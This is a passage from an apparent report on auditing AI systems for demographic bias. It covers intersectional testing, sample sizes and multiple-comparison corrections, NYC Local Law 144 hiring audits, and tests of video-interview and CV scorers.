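| Score | Value if perfectly fair | Tenfold gap in false matches | No gap in false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 1 | 0.99496 | 0.99500 |
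| IR | 1 | 4.47 | 1.41 |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The tenfold gap barely changes FDR because false matches are so rare. IR does reflect the gap, but it is undefined if one group has no false matches. GARBE avoids both problems, and *A comparison of differential performance metrics* (2024) found it the only one of three candidates to meet the criteria for systems that recognise speakers by voice.

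But someone still has to choose GARBE's weight, and no formula can determine how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful arrest. The score also doesn't show which group the errors fall on. Howard and colleagues adjust the Gini coefficient for the number of groups, since its maximum would otherwise be 0.50 for two groups and 0.75 for four. Some of the VLMs that Öztürk and colleagues tested reached exactly these maximums at the strictest threshold, which means all their measured false matches fell in one group.

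NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page for face recognition, lists five measures of disparity side by side, along with the best and worst group rates. It notes that the relative importance of the two types of error depends heavily on the application. ISO/IEC 19795-10 doesn't prescribe a single score either.

Separate limits are better for pass or fail decisions because equal false non-match rates can't offset a tenfold gap in false matches. Setting those limits in advance also prevents a vendor from picking a favourable metric afterwards, so there is much less reason to use a single score. A buyer with 20 systems to compare could still use GARBE to draw up a shortlist, provided the buyer first rejects any system that is too inaccurate for any group.

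## Testing intersectional groups with limited data

A system can have the same error rate for women and men, and for Black and white people, but still have a higher error rate for Black women. In this invented example, the average error rate is 6% for each of those four groups.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 errors in 100 | 2 errors in 100 | 12 in 200 (6%) |
| White | 2 errors in 100 | 10 errors in 100 | 12 in 200 (6%) |
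| Total | 12 in 200 (6%) | 12 in 200 (6%) | 24 in 400 (6%) |

An auditor can only find this failure by testing the combinations directly, and each added trait leaves fewer people in every group.

### Crenshaw and *Gender Shades*

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in a 1989 article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She discussed a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women, noting that the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. Crenshaw argued that looking at race and sex separately could not reveal what had happened to the plaintiffs.

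*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found a similar pattern in three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. The study tested the systems in 2017 on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the share of each group that each system misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
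| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The averages by gender and by skin tone showed a problem but understated it. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of people with darker skin, but the rate was 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

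Adding the separate effects of gender and skin tone would not have predicted IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women either. Compared with lighter-skinned men, the error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both differences to the 0.3% rate for lighter-skinned men gives 18.8%, but the actual rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%.

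Picture quality differed between the countries, so Buolamwini and Gebru also examined the South African portraits separately, since their lighting and poses were consistent. On those portraits, Microsoft's system made errors only on darker-skinned women. These systems are old and were not VLMs, but the case for testing combinations of traits doesn't depend on the type of model.

### How many people an audit would need

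Combining five age bands, three genders, seven ancestries, two disability states and six religions gives 1,260 groups (5 × 3 × 7 × 2 × 6). Adding ten languages raises the total to 12,600.

Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% significance level. The number of independent cases needed in each group is:

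n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

For 1,260 groups, that comes to about 1.4 million people. FHIBE, the image set that Sony built with participants' consent, cost about $156 per participant to collect, excluding quality checks and legal work. At that price, including 1.4 million people would cost about $220 million. An auditor can reuse the same photographs with prompts in ten languages, but would need more speakers to record interviews in those languages.

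FHIBE itself has 1,234 intersectional groups, with a median of nine images each. For groups this small, the 3/n estimate of the maximum error rate after n error-free cases is too rough. The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 28% for nine cases. A system with a perfect score on nine people could therefore still fail for more than a quarter of the group.

A group of nine images may also contain only two people, because FHIBE has about five images per participant. If the system tends to succeed or fail on all of a person's pictures, the auditor effectively has two cases, and the bound rises to 78%.

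Small groups also make it hard to establish a gap in selection rates. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many rejections a group needs before a test at the 5% level shows that it is worse off than everyone else. A group of ten needs six rejections if the system rejects 30% of people overall, and nine if it rejects 50%. If the system rejects 90%, even a group with no successful applicants needs at least 35 members. The retail chain's interview scorer rejects nearly 90% of applicants at its pass mark of 80, so it could turn down all 30 applicants from a small group without producing a significant result.

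### Scores that hide small groups

Some fairness scores give small groups less weight because results for them are less reliable. One measure that Ferrara and colleagues criticise multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A 40-point gap for 1% of applicants then scores 0.4, while a 2-point gap for half of all applicants scores 1. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that such metrics set a lower standard of fairness for smaller groups. An auditor should report uncertainty about a group separately from the harm to it, because a 40-point gap harms each person in a small group just as much.

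*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a different score, which counts only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or 0 if the interval includes zero. A 12-point gap with an interval from 3 to 21 scores 3, but the same gap with an interval from −4 to 28 scores 0.

This score is useful for ranking disparities that an audit has already established. It is a poor basis for a pass mark because the overall score averages across groups, including all the zeros. A provider that tested fewer people would get wider intervals, more zeros and usually a better average.

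### Choosing groups in advance

The simplest way to reduce the number of people needed is to test fewer combinations, chosen based on known harms and what affected people report. For the interview scorer, the auditor might choose Black women, women over 50, Muslim women who wear headscarves, and disabled applicants whose first language isn't English. Comparing these four groups with one shared comparison group would require 5,700 people to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one. That is still almost three times as many people as FHIBE has, but detecting larger gaps requires far fewer.

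The auditor must choose these groups before seeing any results, so will miss harms that nobody expected. Auditors sometimes merge the remaining small groups into an "other" category, which can combine people the system treats very differently. New York City's rules for hiring audits allow an auditor to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

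A hierarchical model estimates the rate for a small group partly from the results for other groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) recommended this approach for sparse data after finding that it gave more reliable estimates than raw rates. In a simple version, the estimate for each group is:

estimate = overall rate + w × (group's raw rate − overall rate), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

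Here σ² is the variance due to chance in a group's raw error rate, and τ² is the variance in true error rates between groups. The larger the group, the smaller σ² is. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by 5 percentage points. If the system errs on two of six people in a group, the raw rate is 33%, w is about 0.14 and the estimate is 13%. If it errs on 200 of 600 people, the raw rate is still 33%, but w is about 0.94 and the estimate is 32%.

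*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible version and tests it on a model that predicted hospital readmissions from patient records, not images. The test samples contained 5,000 patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients.

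Their regression includes a term for each race, age band and gender, a term for each exact combination, and clinical information such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty shrinks terms that the data don't support. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's raw rate, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers chose the penalty that best predicted data that weren't used to fit the regression.

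The estimates were much closer to the true rates than the raw figures were, especially for small groups. The confidence intervals improved less, shrinking by at most 20%, about as much as they would with 56% more people. For the six Hispanic women, that would mean three or four more patients. An earlier Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

The main danger of borrowing strength is that it can hide the kind of harm Crenshaw described. A model trained only on data from men and lighter-skinned women would have predicted an 18.8% error rate for darker-skinned women in IBM's system. Including a term for each combination helps only if the group has enough data to overcome the penalty. Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether these terms improve the fit, which can show that a group's harm exceeds the sum of the separate effects. But that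 test also has little power when groups are small.

Borrowing also doesn't produce useful estimates for every group. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) used a related method on a COVID-19 risk model. The estimates for Black patients were useful even though the model had produced only 11 false negatives among them, but the intervals for American Indian or Alaska Native patients were still too wide. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts next to any modelled estimate, and should not conclude from the estimate alone that a model treats a group fairly.

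### Searching for the worst group

Another approach is to calculate results for every combination and look for the lowest. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, did this for non-VLM image classifiers that guess gender from faces. They combined traits such as race and age with picture conditions such as lighting and image quality. On the UTKFace dataset, one classifier was 92.34% accurate overall but 65.91% accurate in its worst group.

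The search left out groups below a minimum size, but the paper doesn't give that size or any confidence intervals. An accuracy of 65.91% fits 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group had 44 images, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 51% to 78%.

The lowest result in a long list is also likely to be below that group's true rate, because a group is more likely to come last if chance lowered its result. If a classifier had the same true accuracy, 92.34%, in 100 groups of 44 people, the worst group would typically have a measured accuracy of about 82% by chance alone. Chance could therefore explain part of the 26-point gap on UTKFace, but probably not all of it.

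An auditor can correct for this by searching one half of the data and measuring the suspected group again in the other half. But a search of half the data may miss a group that a search of all of it would have found.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing 1,260 groups at the 5% level would produce about 63 false alarms even if the system treated everyone equally. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that lowers the level to 0.00004 and raises the number of people needed per group from about 1,140 to about 3,550.

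The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the groups it flags, rather than to prevent any at all. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and flags that group and all those before it.

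Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups. Bonferroni would flag only the first. As *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains, any flag is false if the system treats every group equally. In that case, the procedure limits the chance of flagging any group.

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to look for disparities in COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. They found that COMPAS predicted reoffending unusually often for Black men under 25 and unusually rarely for white women. These differences don't show by themselves whether the predictions were wrong.

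Both corrections reduce false alarms but make an audit more likely to miss real disparities. That tradeoff is reasonable when an auditor searches hundreds of groups, but a provider could exploit it by adding irrelevant groups until a real disparity is no longer statistically significant. The auditor can prevent this by choosing a short list of groups in advance and testing them separately from the wider search.

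### Collecting more data from the right people

The most reliable remedy is to add more people from the groups being tested. IJB-A, an existing set of 500 people's faces, contained only about 22 darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set with about 270 for *Gender Shades*. They chose people from countries at opposite ends of the skin-tone scale, which made the groups larger and the contrast between them clearer. But auditors could learn little from it about people with medium skin tones, or about Asian or Latin American people.

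Targeted data collection costs money, puts more demands on people from small communities and can attract the kind of fraud that Sony had to screen out of FHIBE.

Image generators can give auditors more pictures of a group without adding data about real people. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) provides 171,000 generated image-text pairs that vary combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics while keeping the rest of the scene similar. With that many images, an auditor can measure precisely how a VLM responds to generated images of older Black women, but the result may be wrong for real older Black women, however many images the auditor adds.

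### Combinatorial interaction testing

Synthetic images also let an auditor sample combinations of traits systematically. Bin, Choi and colleagues borrowed a method for this from software testing in *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. The method picks a small set of tests in which every pair of traits appears at least once, so the auditor doesn't have to test every full combination.

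Their example has three traits with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Gender | Disability | Body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | Yes | Thin |
| 2 | Male | No | Fat |
| 3 | Female | Yes | Fat |
| 4 | Female | No | Thin |

The reduction in tests grows with the number of traits. For the 1,260 groups, covering every pair of traits takes at least 42 tests, because each of the seven ancestries has to appear with each of the six religions. Covering every combination of three traits would take at least 210.

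Bin and colleagues applied the method to ViLT, an early VLM, using six types of trait: age, gender, location, appearance, disability, and race and ethnicity. They used an image generator to create a picture of a person for each selected combination, then asked ViLT questions such as "Is this person a child?" They measured how much ViLT's accuracy varied across combinations and the largest difference in accuracy between any two. They report severe disparities that did not appear when traits were tested one at a time.

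Their worked example, which compares people with and without a wheelchair, is less striking. Its four probabilities for "child" range from 0.001 to 0.094. The highest is 94 times the lowest, but all four are far below 0.5, so ViLT's most likely answer would have been "no" every time.

Covering each pair once can find pairs to test further, but it can't estimate an error rate. A conventional software bug usually appears every time a program receives the faulty combination, so one test can find it. But a VLM might fail on only 4% of the pictures of a group, in which case a test with one picture would miss the problem 96% of the time. The true error rate could be as high as 95% after one correct answer, or as low as 5% after one error.

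The design can also miss a failure that occurs only when three traits combine. None of the four tests above includes a thin disabled woman, so a failure that affects only thin disabled women would go unnoticed. When a test fails, the auditor can't tell which pair of traits caused it. The next step is to test the suspected pair on many new images, varying one trait at a time, and then recruit real people if the effect persists.

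### What 30 faces per group can show

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five small open VLMs (two versions of Qwen-2.5-VL, two of LLaVA-1.5, and Gemma-3-4B) on 420 face photographs, 30 for each of 14 combinations of race and gender. The models had to choose from 32 labels, including "homemaker", "business owner" and "criminal", although a cropped face doesn't show anyone's job. One kind of prompt asked for a label alone, another for a label with reasons, and a third for the three best labels with reasons.

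The models mostly gave "homemaker" and "social worker" to women, and "business owner" and "criminal" to men. They gave the first two labels to Indian women more often than to women of any other race. Separate averages for women and for Indian people could have hidden this pattern.

Asking the models for reasons changed the results slightly but did not remove the skew. The peak count of "criminal" labels, summed over the five models, fell from 8 to 5, which is weak evidence that reasoning helps. If 13 labels fell at random between two prompts, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur about 58% of the time. The study gives counts without confidence intervals, and a model that labeled none of a group's 30 faces "criminal" could still have a true rate of almost 10% for that group.

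The written reasons are more informative than the counts. Qwen's smaller model cited a smile as a reason to label one man an engineer and one woman a homemaker. It also labelled a man in a turban "criminal" and cited the turban, while a LLaVA model cited a turban as a reason for "homemaker". Desai and colleagues conclude that the reasons may be after-the-fact justifications, and that the labels may depend on features the models did not mention. A neutral explanation from the interview scorer therefore does not prove that an applicant's race or sex had no effect, and counterfactual pairs are a better check for an auditor to use.

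### Reporting a group that is too small to measure

Tang and colleagues propose issuing a "certificate of fairness" when their test fails to find a disparity. An auditor should not adopt that rule, because the groups with the least data would be the easiest to certify. A system that rejects half of all applicants could reject eight people in a group of ten without a significant result, according to the limits that Ferrara and colleagues calculated.

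A safer rule is that the audit report names any group too small to measure, states the highest error rate that the data can't rule out for that group, and doesn't count the group as passed. In the invented results below, the auditor decided in advance that the interview scorer may wrongly reject at most 10% of the qualified applicants in any group. The bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

| Group | Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Bound on the true rate | Result |
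|---|---|---|---|
| White women under 40 | 12 of 400 | At most 5% | Passed |
| Disabled applicants whose first language isn't English | 14 of 40 | At least 22% | Failed |
| Black women over 60 | 0 of 9 | At most 28% | Not established |
| Sikh men with a speech disability | None tested | None | Not tested |

The second row shows that a small sample can still prove a large harm. The third row has no errors, but it can't count as a pass because its upper bound of 28% is well above the limit. If no one in a group is wrongly rejected, the auditor needs at least 29 independent cases to bring the upper bound down to 10%.

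An auditor can always think of another untested combination, so no system can pass completely, and the audit report should not suggest otherwise. To keep the list manageable, the auditor can name every group chosen in advance and give only the number of other combinations with too little data. If exact counts could identify real applicants, the auditor can write "fewer than ten" and give a bound of "28% or higher".

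The chain could protect people in these groups before it has more data by letting any applicant ask for a recruiter to watch the interview, without having to disclose a disability or religion. Meanwhile, it could keep collecting voluntary test recordings until it has enough from each group to judge the results.

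## Auditing hiring systems

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, since July 2023. The audits published under this law are the best public record of what employers do when they have to test for bias. They include little about how an applicant's face, voice or surroundings affect a tool's output, so evidence on video interviews has to come from other sources.

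### What Local Law 144 requires and omits

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The retail chain's interview scorer would qualify if the chain hired in New York, because nobody watches the interviews that get a failing score. The law might not cover an employer that gave the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

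An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The city can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio compares groups' selection rates if the tool selects applicants, or the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median if the tool scores them. Employers rarely set their pass mark at the median, however. In the two equal-sized groups with average interview scores of 70 and 67, the shares above the median would be 56% and 44%, a ratio of 0.79. At the chain's actual pass mark of 80, the ratio was 0.61.

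The law does not require auditors to test for bias by disability, age, pregnancy or language. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a case that shows what such an audit can miss. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued a tutoring company, claiming that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. Suppose such software rejects the oldest 5% of women and 3% of men, and passes half of everyone else. The selection rates would be 47.5% for women and 48.5% for men, so the impact ratio by sex would be a reassuring 0.98.

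In an audit of 50,000 applicants, the exemption for groups below 2% of the data could exclude a group of 999 people, which is easily large enough to reveal a serious gap. Because the law sets no pass mark, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though discrimination law still applies.

### What 116 published audits show

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching because New York City keeps no central collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Two of the researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

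In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study by Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the ratios in the 13 audit reports it collected were above 0.8. This seems more favourable, but the two figures count different things. If an audit has 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is about 56%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the 96% figure even if more than half of audits had a ratio below 0.8.

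Some of the audits contained almost no information about the tool. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one audit used a Python function to generate random scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores drawn in the same way for every group give impact ratios close to 1 on average, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

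When an audit uses real records, several employers can pool their data, and an employer can rely on the audit even if it contributed little or no data of its own. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in audits posted by different employers, mostly of tools from HireVue, a company known for video interviews. They could not establish why the results matched. An applicant to any of these employers can't tell whether the published figures describe that employer's decisions.

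The researchers also could not identify the job in 62% of the audits or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had an identifiable follow-up in 2024, although the law requires a new audit each year while a tool is in use.

Some vendors and auditors still drew broad conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Anyone who declares that a tool has passed should have to follow published criteria.

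### How missing data can change the result

In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants. The law requires the auditor to report how many applicants this affects, but not how many of them the tool selected.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could change each ratio. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then:

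s/(n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Both bounds are calculated by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to this group. The lower bound applies if the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound applies if it selected them all.

Suppose a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to be Black, another 100 applicants have no recorded race, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5.

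| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All are Black and none was selected | 90 ÷ 300 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All are Black and all were selected | 190 ÷ 300 = 0.63 | 1.27 |

The published ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, but the data also allow a clear failure.

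Among the ratios for which the researchers could calculate bounds, 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided the missing applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Many of the audits therefore could not rule out discrimination by the tools, although these results don't show that it occurred.

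An employer could narrow the range at no cost by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 40 of the 100. The selection rate for Black applicants is lowest if all 60 rejected unknown applicants are Black and the 40 selected are not, which gives 90 ÷ 260 and an impact ratio of 0.69. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 130 ÷ 240 and a ratio of 1.08.

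But these bounds keep the comparison group's selection rate at 0.5, and some of the unknown applicants may belong to that group. If the group has 200 known members and the 40 unknown applicants who were selected also belong to it, its rate rises to 140 ÷ 240, or 0.58. The lowest ratio for Black applicants then falls from 0.69 to 0.59. An auditor should therefore let both groups' rates vary when calculating the worst case.

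### Weak enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports these findings:

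- When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department.
- The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
- The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

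The department had also received very few complaints and had not checked whether its complaint system worked, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Even a working hotline would probably miss most violations, because a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated other applicants. Regular inspections by staff who can demand the underlying data would be more effective.

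The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### 4.2 million applications at one vendor

The largest independent study of a hiring tool in use shows that an audit can be misleading even with real data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications, obtained from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

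The pymetrics tool scored applicants on online games, not images or interviews. They played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, above 0.8.

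Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.74% of applications.

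An invented example with two jobs shows how pooling hides such a gap.

| Job | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

The Black applicants who lose a chance at the finance job gain nothing from the higher pass rate in sales.

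Pooling results across jobs can reverse a gap. Suppose a hiring system passes 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants for a warehouse job, and 20% of Black and 40% of white applicants for an office job. It fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs. But if 400 of 500 Black applicants apply for the warehouse job and 400 of 500 white applicants apply for the office job, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled pass rates are 52% for Black applicants and 48% for white applicants.

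Grouping similar jobs did not solve the problem in the pymetrics data. When the researchers pooled positions by broad occupation, the ratios stayed above 0.8 for every racial group in every occupation except architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's official example audit appears to merge data from different positions and employers. An auditor who follows that example could miss what this study found.

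#### How strong the evidence is

Race was missing for 59.83% of applicants. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact, because they could not count affected people who had not stated their race and had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 people had stated theirs. That is a good argument about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't. The bounds that Gerchick and colleagues used would be too wide to help, because with race missing for so many applicants, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

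The study also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Adverse impact can start an investigation under US law, but an employer can defend a tool by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

The results are more worrying because the vendor aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. It did not always succeed, possibly because the applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom it tested the model. A vendor's test before launch therefore can't replace an audit of each employer's real applicants.

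#### Rejection by every employer

Earlier critics feared that a widely sold tool would reject the same person everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found some support for this. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴) if each position independently rejected applicants at the overall average rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none.

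In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But with more realistic choices of job, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions.

Part of this effect arises because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications. An interview scorer that records a new video for each job might produce less repetition, unless it marks applicants down for something that stays the same across videos, such as an accent.

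### Video interviews, speech and photographs

Unlike a game, a recorded interview exposes the applicant's speech, face, clothes and room to the tool.

The published tests of commercial interview tools are few, small and mostly older than today's VLMs. In the best-known test, from 2021, a reporter answered an interview app's questions entirely in German. Consumer Reports recounts that the app gave her 6 out of 9 for her English. A single test can't establish an error rate, but this one shows that the app could return a plausible English score for answers given in German, and an employer who saw only the score would have had no warning.

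Also in 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the company Retorio, which rated personality from short videos. They had an actress give the same answers in each video, but her ratings changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf, or had a bookshelf behind her. The software was not a modern VLM, but an auditor can cheaply repeat the test on any current product.

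HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Dropping the images removes one source of bias, but errors in the transcript can be another. In research on AI hiring published in 2025, the legal scholar Natalie Sheard cited one system that got fewer than 10% of words wrong for native English speakers in the US, but up to 22% for some non-native speakers.

A word error matters only if it changes the score, so an auditor should test the two together. The auditor can have people transcribe the recordings accurately, then score both versions. These results are invented:

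| First language | Average score from the machine transcript | Average score from the human transcript |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74 | 75 |
| Polish | 68 | 73 |
| Gap | 6 | 2 |

Transcription errors explain 4 of the 6 points. The provider could fix these errors with a better speech recogniser. The other 2 points may come from differences in the answers, or from a scorer that penalises unusual phrasing even when the meaning is clear.

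#### Deaf applicants

In March 2025, the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, Intuit made her take an automated HireVue interview and refused her request for human captioning. After rejecting her, it advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue denied the allegations and said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in the interview.

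If HireVue is right, an audit of its scoring model would have found nothing relevant to her case. The alleged harm came from the interview platform and the refusal of captions. An audit of an interview system should therefore examine both how applicants receive the questions and how the system scores the answers.

Some deaf applicants speak, with accents that speech recognisers transcribe badly, while others sign, so any voice on the recording is the interpreter's. A test that includes only deaf people who speak could miss a system that gives signing applicants a zero for "vocal energy". The auditor should recruit volunteers from both groups and check whether typed answers or a live interview give them the same chance as other applicants.

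#### Photographs beside CVs

In some countries, such as Germany, applicants often include a photograph on their CV. A VLM given the CV as an image also processes the photograph, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

Human recruiters react strongly to a headscarf in an application photograph. For a 2016 study, the economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent almost 1,500 applications to German employers, using photographs of the same woman and similar qualifications. Employers invited the applicant to an interview 18.8% of the time when she had a German name and 13.5% when she had a Turkish one. When she had the Turkish name and wore a headscarf in the photograph, the rate was 4.2%. A VLM audit needs to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the picture, as this study did.

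Existing VLM tests don't show how much a photograph on a CV matters compared with, say, ten years of experience. VIGNETTE has models choose whom to hire, but from a picture without a CV. An auditor can measure the photograph's effect by having the model score each CV with several different photographs and once with none. If the photograph changes the score, the employer should remove it before the model reads the CV.

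### Tests that the law does not ask for

The table sets out what an audit of an interview or CV scorer should add to the Local Law 144 calculation.

| Test | How to run it | What Local Law 144 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | Calculate ratios for each job at the employer's own pass mark | Rates above the median for scoring tools, with pooling allowed |
| Missing data | Report how many unknown applicants passed, and calculate bounds | Only the number of unknown applicants |
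| Age and disability | Compare pass rates from voluntary records, and recruit disabled volunteers | Nothing |
| Transcription | Score machine and human transcripts of the same interviews, by accent and speech disability | Nothing |
| Appearance and setting | Repeat the same answers with different clothes, lighting and backgrounds | Nothing |
| CV photographs | Score each CV with different photographs and with none | Nothing |
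| Alternative routes | Compare waiting times and results for applicants who ask for another kind of interview | A notice that applicants can ask |
| Dropouts | Compare who starts the interview with who finishes it | Nothing |
| Validity | Check whether scores predict performance in the job | Nothing |

A small employer can't run all of these well. It should start by checking its own pass rates for each job, which requires no new recordings, and then test transcription, where the evidence of unequal errors is strongest. The provider is better placed to test appearance and photographs, because the results would help all its customers.

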